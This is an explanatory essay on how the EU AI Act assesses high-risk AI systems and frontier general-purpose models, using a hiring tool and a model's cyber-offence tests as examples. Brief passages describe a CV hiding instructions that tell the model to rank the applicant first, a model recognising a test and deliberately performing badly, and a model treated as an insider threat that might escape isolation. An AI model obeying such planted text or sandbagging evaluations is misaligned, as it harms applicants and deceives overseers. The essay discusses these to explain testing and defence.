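# Safety assessment before deployment under the EU AI Act, and what happens when the system changes

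## How the AI Act regulates AI products and models

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, sets rules for companies and public bodies that make, sell or use artificial intelligence in Europe. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, binds them directly in every member state. In her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators have issued. Some of the Act's heaviest duties apply before a product reaches its first customer, when the company has to assess the product and document the result. AI products keep changing after that, so the Act also has to specify how long the assessment remains valid.

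The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about AI systems, meaning working products, including their software, prompts, tools and filters. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The Act therefore regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. In July 2026 the legislators amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

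### The logic of product-safety law

For AI systems, the legislators borrowed the method that the EU already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. The law sets fairly general requirements, and standards organisations write technical standards that explain how to meet them. If a maker follows one of these "harmonised standards", its product is presumed to comply. The maker checks the product against the requirements, keeps a technical file as evidence and declares in writing that the product conforms. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the evidence first. Public authorities act mostly after the sale, when they can demand the file, inspect the product and order the company to withdraw or recall it.

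*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines the CE mark as a marking by which a provider "indicates" that a system conforms. The mark is the provider's own statement, and often no official has examined the product.

### Two regimes and four roles

Only a minority of AI systems come under this method. Most pose limited or no risk, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, and their makers have few obligations, though some must disclose the use of AI. At the other end of the risk scale, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the supply of "nudification" apps.

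High-risk systems fall in between. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. First, a system qualifies if it is a product regulated under existing product law, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. Second, a system qualifies if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is for, and the provider's advertising counts as evidence of that purpose. Two products that run on identical software can therefore fall into different classes.

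The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, regardless of how it is later used. Providers must generally provide documentation to the regulator and to companies that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk is the risk that those capabilities cause harm that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through products that contain the model. Only the Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

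Who owes what depends on a company's role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a mapping of the Act's actors, counts six main categories, importers and distributors among them. For products that change, these matter most:

- A **provider** develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system in its work.
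- A **downstream provider** builds a model into a system.
- A **downstream modifier** changes a general-purpose model that another company made, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, usually on a small amount of data.

Article 3 does not define "downstream modifier", so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot tell from the definitions alone whether it has become the provider of a new model.

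### One hiring tool under both regimes

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and shows recruiters the best five. The tool sends each CV to an AI company's large language model. A supermarket chain buys the tool to fill its vacancies.

The AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. The software company is a downstream provider, and its product is a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Employment* gives a ranking tool of this type as an example. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The supermarket chain is a deployer, with lighter duties that concern how it uses the tool.

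Small differences in function can decide whether a tool is exempt. In the same set of examples, the Commission exempts a tool that only schedules interviews and one that only organises CVs into a searchable database. A company that adds a "top five" list to its CV database loses the exemption and takes on the full set of high-risk duties, even though the change may take only an afternoon to program.

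The AI company's assessment of systemic risk deals with large-scale harm from advanced capabilities. It is no evidence on the main question about the hiring tool, which is whether the tool pushes women or applicants with disabilities down a supermarket's shortlist. The software company has to answer that question, though it did not control the model's training and may know little about it. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's updated text, therefore requires the software company to have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to this clause by name and made breaches of it punishable by fines. An exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. Read literally, the clause requires a company that downloads an open general-purpose model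 for a high-risk product to have a written agreement with whoever published it, which will be awkward in practice.

Roles can also change. The supermarket chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the hiring tool, makes a substantial modification to it, or uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which a chatbot company can do in its terms of use.

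Which authority supervises the hiring tool depends on whether the companies that provide the tool and the model are related. If the AI company sold the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model under the amended Article 75. When the two companies are unrelated, a national authority normally supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The think tank CERRE finds in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real value chains are far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act specifies. The hiring tool is a simple case, with only three companies involved.

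### No licence and no proof of safety

For nearly all AI systems and models, the Act does not require companies to prove safety or obtain approval before selling them, although people often describe it that way.

Article 3 defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets a set of requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider has to show that it looked for risks, reduced them and can justify those that remain, so it can meet every requirement and still sell a hiring tool that sometimes makes unfair mistakes.

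The software company also does not need anyone's permission. Under *Article 43*, also on the European Commission's site, providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools, carry out the assessment themselves, without a notified body. Outside assessment is required for some biometric systems, chiefly where the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, and for products whose own safety laws require it, such as many medical devices. Regulation 2026/1744 clarifies that an AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use third-party assessment where the product's own law leaves a choice. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

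General-purpose models need no licence either. A provider that has signed the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice explains in a Model Report to the AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. The AI Office can ask questions, investigate and impose fines, but the provider decides whether to release the model.

Much therefore depends on the company's honesty and on the authorities' ability to check afterwards. For systems in its remit, the AI Office can now enter business premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. However, it may not have enough staff to use these powers. The amendment entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

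### The timetable after July 2026

The Act's rules start in stages. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's (2025) questions and answers on the Act. The rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. It did not change the date for general-purpose models.

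| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (the uses in Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, the explanatory part of Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Under the product-safety method, a provider without harmonised standards has to work out alone what a general requirement means for its product, and it gets no presumption of compliance. Both delays would have affected some biometric providers. Without standards or common specifications to apply, they must use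 a notified body under Article 43, and a notified body can only do this work once a national authority has designated it.

The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, although the legislators urge the Commission in the recitals to have standards and guidance ready in time. If the standards are late again, companies will have to meet the requirements without them, unless the legislators intervene again. AI in machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

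As of December 2026, no provider yet has to meet the high-risk requirements, and some will remain exempt for longer. If the software company lawfully puts its hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design, at which point all the high-risk requirements apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The grace period spares companies from reworking old products immediately, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a change would make the tool fairer or safer.

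The difficulty also affects new products, because a provider assesses and documents a system or model as it stands on a certain day. A few months later, the software company may have rewritten the hiring tool's prompts, fine-tuned the model on its customers' past decisions or connected the tool to a new source of data, and the AI company may have replaced the underlying model with its successor. Applicants then encounter a version that nobody has assessed, under a declaration that a company signed for an earlier one. Providers would struggle to ship even a correction if every change required a new assessment, but the first assessment would soon be of little use if no change did. The law therefore has to distinguish changes that require a new assessment from those that don't.

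## What must be shown before a high-risk system is sold

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and that the company runs a quality management system. Whether a later change calls for a new assessment depends on what this first one established.

The requirements contain almost no numbers. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Much of a provider's work is therefore deciding what is good enough for a particular product and justifying that decision.

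### The requirements and the evidence for them

Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The natural evidence is a risk register, which records the cause of each hazard, the countermeasure, how it was tested and who accepted the remaining risk. For the hiring tool, one entry might be that recruiters under time pressure never look past the top five candidates. The provider need not deal with risks that it cannot reduce through design or information, such as a store manager's prejudices at the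 interview.

Under Article 10, the provider documents where its training, validation and test data came from, how it prepared them, what gaps they have and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A provider would typically produce a data sheet for each dataset and a written analysis of bias.

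The software company that sells the hiring tool did not train the model inside it, and the AI company that did is unlikely to hand over its training data. Article 10 applies only to the test data when developing a system does not involve training a model. It is unclear whether a company can rely on this exception when someone else trained the model in its product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through this situation with a bank's software and compliance teams. They argue that gaps in what the model's supplier discloses can keep the provider from collecting the evidence it needs. Using an open-source model solves only part of the problem, because its inner workings remain hard to interpret.

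To test for bias, a provider may also need data that EU law specially protects, such as data on ethnic origin or disability. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a, so that providers can use it now, while they prepare. A provider may use the data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not give other parties access to them. The ban on outside access is hard to meet for a tool that sends every CV to another company's model.

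Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations afterwards. As evidence, the provider supplies a specification of the log and sample records. A useful log for the hiring tool would contain each applicant's score, the recruiter's decision, and the versions of the model and prompts that produced the score. Without the versions, nobody could later tell which version had scored a rejected applicant.

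Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers (the customers who use the system) instructions that state its intended purpose, its measured accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Deployers have to follow these instructions, so any limits in them also restrict how deployers may use the system.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The provider could test this oversight by planting bad rankings among good ones and counting how many of the bad ones recruiters catch. A screenshot of an "override" button would be weak evidence by comparison.

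Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider states the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, and shows that the system withstands errors and deliberate attacks. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV that tells the model to rank them first. The evidence is test reports, including reports on simulated attacks. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

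### The quality system and the technical file

In addition to these product requirements, Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and handling modifications, and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. An assessor who examines one version of a product learns little about how carefully the company will build the next one. The quality management system is the main evidence of that, so it is especially important for software that changes every few weeks.

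Article 11 requires the provider to prepare a technical file before the sale, and Annex IV describes what it must contain. The file identifies the version of the system and describes its design, its data and any pre-trained components from other companies. It explains why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate and includes the risk management documentation and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also includes the plan for monitoring the system after the sale and any changes the provider has planned in advance. The provider must keep the file up to date and hold it for the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

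Under the amended Act, small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" (the next size up) may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system.

### Two routes through the assessment

Article 43 provides two main procedures. In the first, internal control under Annex VI, the provider does everything itself:

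1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical file and judges whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its actual design and development process, and its monitoring after the sale, are consistent with the file.

Annex VII brings in a notified body:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another one.
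2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It examines the technical file, with access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own.
4. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model itself, including its parameters.
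5. It issues a certificate if the system conforms. If the training data are the reason for a failure, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
6. It returns for periodic audits of the quality management system.

Providers assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control, in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including law enforcement and migration. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition and emotion recognition. Most of the uses that legislators singled out as dangerous to people's rights therefore get no outside assessment.

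| System | Who assesses it | Longest life of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | the provider | no certificate |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | the provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 4 years, if a notified body issues one |
| Other biometric systems | a notified body | 4 years |
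| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | whoever the product's own law specifies | 5 years, if a notified body issues one |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment required for systems that the AI Office supervises. It delegates the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

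For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment under the law governing the product. If that law lets manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body when they apply harmonised standards, they may do so only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Manufacturers cannot use this option until such standards or specifications exist.

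### Declaration, CE mark, registration and expiry

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance (Article 47). It also affixes the CE mark, which for software can be a digital mark in the interface (Article 48). If the system's use is listed in Annex III, the provider registers itself and the system in an EU database before the sale (Article 49). Most entries are public and include the declaration and the instructions for use, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can read them. Law enforcement and migration systems go into a closed section of the database, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

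Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most the period shown in the table. The notified body can extend it by up to the same period after a re-assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements.

Unlike systems examined by an outside body, self-assessed systems have no certificate that expires, so they face no fixed date for reassessment. The provider has to keep the declaration up to date, but the hiring tool could stay on sale for ten years under its first assessment if the company never made a substantial modification, meaning a change that requires a new assessment.

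### Most of the standards are still missing

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into methods and measurements. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system built to it has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the system has to show where it falls short. According to the Commission's standardisation request, the presumption covers only the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard addresses.

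The first standard to reach the Official Journal covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption. It helps companies organise themselves under Article 17, but it does not specify how much bias in the software company's ranking is too much. Article 40, which creates the presumption of conformity, does not mention Article 17, though the legislators assumed in the 2026 amendment that standards could also give a presumption for the provider's organisational duties.

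The other standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's research service and August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the European Union. In October 2025 they set up a small drafting group for six of the most delayed standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and aimed to have the key standards available in the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October 2026 the quality management standard was still the only harmonised one.

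Of the remaining standards, those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public comment as drafts in July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Those on bias and on data quality, which matter most for hiring, were due to reach that stage only in September. After public comment, drafts still have to be revised, approved, published and listed by the Commission, so these two could easily arrive a few months before the December 2027 deadline, or after it. Standards on transparency and human oversight are also under development, according to a list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

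Official guidance has not yet filled the gap. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the obligations for later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

Technical committees may thus decide how much unequal treatment a hiring tool is allowed to show, which is as much a political question as an engineering one. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in this work. In the same case, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission.

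### Notified bodies are late as well

Before designating a testing company as a notified body, a national authority checks its independence and competence. The 2026 amendment lets companies that already work under product law file a single application for both roles. It also introduces codes that specify what each body may assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body with expertise in medical devices therefore won't automatically qualify to assess a language model inside one.

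Progress on designation has been slow. In 2026 Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that almost two years available for setting up national designation procedures had gone "largely unused". *EU's AI Watchdog*, published by BriefGlance, reported that the testing company DEKRA had become the first body accredited for high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms technical competence, but DEKRA also needs designation before it can issue certificates under the Act.

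As a stopgap, legislators allowed existing notified bodies for regulated products to assess the AI in those products, provided an authority has already checked the bodies against some of the Act's criteria. The bodies must apply for a proper designation by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's recitals, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. On that reading, it helps only manufacturers who have their products assessed early.

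### Version 1.0 of the hiring tool

None of this directly affects the hiring tool, which needs no notified body. Suppose the software company is preparing to sell version 1.0. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The company first writes down the intended purpose, which is to rank applicants for supermarket shop-floor jobs from CVs in German so that recruiters can decide whom to interview. It then works out where errors could arise. Punzi and colleagues divide such tools into stages that extract information from the CV, represent it numerically, score it and produce a shortlist, after which a recruiter decides. A mistake at an early stage can look like a weakness of the applicant. For example, if the software misreads a two-column CV, it may omit five years of experience before the model scores the applicant.

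For its tests, the company collects 200 past vacancies with 20 applicants each. Two experienced recruiters judge together which applicants were suitable, without knowing whom the employer hired. On average, they find eight suitable applicants per vacancy. Using the real hiring decisions as the correct answers would be cheaper, but the tool could then score well by repeating any biases the employer had.

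Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The company therefore dates and signs its test plan before it runs any tests. Otherwise it could look at the results first and pick thresholds that the tool passes.

| Test (illustrative figures) | Threshold | First run | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shortlisted applicants who were suitable | at least 80% | 84% | 83% |
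| Suitable women's chance of being shortlisted, relative to suitable men's | at least 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CV pairs in which mentioning a disability changed the shortlist | at most 2% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Hidden instructions that got an unsuitable applicant shortlisted | at most 1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Shortlists that stayed the same in a repeat run | at least 95% | 97% | 97% |

The tool fails the disability test. The company wrote 1,000 pairs of artificial CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair mentioned a disability. In 60 pairs, the mention changed who made the shortlist. The company adds a filter that removes such mentions before the model scores the CV. It then repeats all the tests on fresh CVs, because a tool adjusted to one set of CVs may do worse on others. Accuracy drops by a point, and the tool passes.

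The artificial pairs show whether the model reacts to the word "disability", but not whether it marks down long gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill. To find that out, the company would need data on real applicants with disabilities, which Article 4a may then allow it to use. If its test set contained only 80 suitable applicants with disabilities, the share of them who made the shortlist would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The company records this uncertainty as a remaining risk in its register and warns customers about it in the instructions.

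The company also states in the instructions that 83% of shortlisted applicants in the tests were suitable, and that it has not tested the tool for management jobs or for CVs in other languages. In the technical file, it records the exact version of the language model, the prompts and the new filter. After the three steps of internal control, the managing director signs the declaration, the developers add a digital CE mark to the login page, and the company registers the tool. The company can then sell version 1.0 to the supermarket chain.

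### How much a self-assessment proves

Critics can object that this procedure proves little, because an honest company and a cynical one could both write files that satisfy the wording of Articles 9 to 15. In the example, the company chose the metrics, thresholds and test data, and it profits if the tool passes. Its declared accuracy of 83% is true. But with eight suitable applicants for five places, the same test also shows that the tool left out 48% of suitable applicants, and the company could have declared that figure instead. Even a perfect tool would leave out three in eight, so neither figure is obviously the right one to declare.

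Defenders of self-assessment reply that it binds companies because they can be held to account later. The signature makes the company responsible, and breaches of a provider's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). An authority can demand the file for ten years, and under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain it through that authority. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision and sue under anti-discrimination law.

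But the threat of a lawsuit is weaker for hiring tools than for most products. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and an unfair rejection is none of these. A discrimination claim would usually target the employer rather than the company that built the tool.

The reply is convincing when a company skips the tests, hides bad results or changes a threshold afterwards, because a dated and signed file can help prove it. It is much less convincing when a company openly chose an easy test, because an authority must then show that the test was inadequate, and without a standard on bias it has little to judge the test against. The missing standards weaken enforcement as well as making compliance harder.

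Evidence on compliance costs is thin. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. If the software company updated its tool every month and paid the full amount each time, it would spend roughly €286,000 to €485,000 a year. Repeat assessments would cost less than that, because the company could reuse its quality management system and much of the file. There is no track record yet of how long an assessment takes, because the duty to carry one out has not started.

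## What must be shown before a frontier model is released

If the hiring tool uses a language model with systemic risk, the AI company that made the model must do its own assessment, covering dangers such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the release of an engineered virus. The Act gives this company only four short duties, compared with seven articles of requirements for the software company that sells the tool. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code, under which the AI company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

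### Notification and the four duties

The company must first notify the Commission. Under *Article 52* (European Commission text), it must do so within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, usually by crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of it becoming known that the model will meet them. According to *Recital 112* (Mishcon's site), companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance. A company that decides on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission within weeks, before the model exists. It can include arguments that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

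*Article 55* then requires the provider to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it cause harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that come from developing, selling or using the model
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack and theft

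The legislators did not specify which tests a provider must run or which results would be too dangerous.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in much of this. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter at the time the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

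OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

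Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A provider could also rely on a harmonised standard, but none yet covers these duties. In practice, non-signatories may find it hard to avoid following the Code. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way. The Code's drafters state that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

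### The Framework

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it manages systemic risk. In it, the company sets out:

- when during development it will run quick, lighter tests
- which results would make a risk unacceptable, and why it drew the line there
- which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable
- when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now
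- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decision to go ahead

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted an *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It combines the Code with other sources, including California's law on frontier AI, so a company may be able to use one document in both the EU and California.

The company must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. It should therefore know the company's criteria about a week before release, even if the test results arrive later.

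### The four named risks

Every signatory must examine four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for instance when a model makes it much easier for an amateur to produce a pathogen.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, such as automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws on a large scale.
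- Harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code lists discrimination as one example. The company could conclude that a bias in its model, repeated in hundreds of hiring products, is a systemic risk, but the Code does not require it to.

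### The full assessment

Before the first release, the company goes through a cycle of four steps:

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each. One might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to attack hospitals.
2. It analyses each risk. It collects outside information such as incident records and expert opinion, tests the model, works out how the harm would unfold, and estimates its probability and severity.
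3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

The estimate in the second step can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is realistic, since nobody has good statistics on catastrophes that have never happened, but it makes two companies' estimates hard to compare.

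The Code sets stricter requirements for the tests themselves. A model can look harmless because it refuses a dangerous request but would comply if the request were worded slightly differently, or because it recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Testers must therefore try to bring out its full abilities. They must match the skill and resources of the attackers in the scenario, give the model the tools it would have in real products, and have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing a test.

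Outside evaluators must also test the model. The company chooses them, but they may not depend on it financially, and it may not control their conclusions. A company can go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat their absence as an additional uncertainty. Outside testing is not required for a model shown to be no more dangerous than one already assessed.

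### Risk tiers and the safety margin

To decide what is acceptable, the company divides each of the four named risks into tiers. Each tier describes measurable model capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The company states in its Framework which safeguards each tier requires.

The provider must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, users may find ways to get more out of the model after release, and safeguards may fail. The Code does not specify its size.

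Suppose the AI company tests its new model on 50 simulated break-ins into the networks of small firms. It defines a tier called "can break into a small firm without expert help", which a model reaches when it completes at least 25 of the 50. As a safety margin, the company treats a model as having reached the tier once it completes 20.

| Test (illustrative figures) | Break-ins completed, out of 50 |
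|---|---|
| Company's own testers, safeguards off | 17 |
| Outside evaluators, safeguards off | 22 |
| Outside evaluators, safeguards on | 3 |

The company would release the model without further safeguards if it relied only on its own testers' result. But the outside evaluators give the model more time and better tools, and it completes 22 break-ins, above the limit of 20. The company therefore adds the filter its Framework requires for this tier, which detects and blocks requests for help with attacks. With the filter on, evaluators who do their best to get around it complete only three break-ins, and the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

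With only 50 tasks, chance alone could move the result in this example by about seven tasks in either direction, more than the five-task margin the company allowed. A careful company would run more tasks or widen the margin.

A signatory has promised not to proceed if the risk remains unacceptable. It can withhold the model, restrict access, such as by offering it only to vetted users at first, or keep working on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. The promise also covers further development and internal use, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act itself covers them.

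### Security against theft

A filter cannot stop someone who steals the model from running it without the filter. The company must therefore specify which attackers its security can withstand, including outside hackers and disloyal employees. The drafters describe the outside hackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure, but no inside access. The company must judge whether to prepare for the intelligence service of a large country as well, which could spend far more.

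The required measures include encryption, a register of every copy of the model, background checks on staff and regular simulated attacks. The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, so the company must run it in isolated environments that the model cannot easily leave. These duties end if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, and they do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

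### What goes into the first Model Report

The company collects all this in a Model Report for the AI Office.

| Part of the report | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| The model | its design, training, abilities and expected uses, and the instructions and principles meant to guide its behaviour |
| The reasons for going ahead | why the risks are acceptable, with which safety margins, when that reasoning would fail, and how the company reached its decision |
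| The evidence | risk scenarios and estimates, all relevant test results, how testers obtained them, and sample inputs and outputs |
| The safeguards | every safety and security measure, and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside opinions | available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for testing without outside evaluators |
| What may come next | plans for developing the model over the next six months, and discoveries that could change the risks of AI more widely |

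The samples help the AI Office interpret the scores. If a model completes 17 of 50 break-ins, an official will want to know whether it failed the other 33 because it lacked the skill, it refused, or the test software crashed. The company must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to confirm a result, because a behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten would be missing from all five 59% of the time.

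Under Measure 7.2, the company must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the example, it might list three: attackers find a reliable way around the filter, new tools raise the unfiltered score well above 22, or somebody steals the model. If one of these occurs, the company has grounds to update the report. The hiring tool's technical file need not contain a comparable list, so the software company can declare its product compliant without writing down what would make the declaration wrong. On this point, the voluntary code suits changing products better than the binding rules for high-risk systems do.

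Much of the report stays confidential. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive parts. Outside researchers have no right to see the tests run on the model.

### What kind of proof this is

In a Model Report, the company argues that its own criteria are sensible and that its model meets them. Another company could place the same tier at 40 break-ins instead of 25, find that an identical model falls far short of it, and release the model without a filter. It would have to justify that choice, and the AI Office could object that the tier is inappropriate. But, as with bias in the hiring tool, there would be no official threshold to cite.

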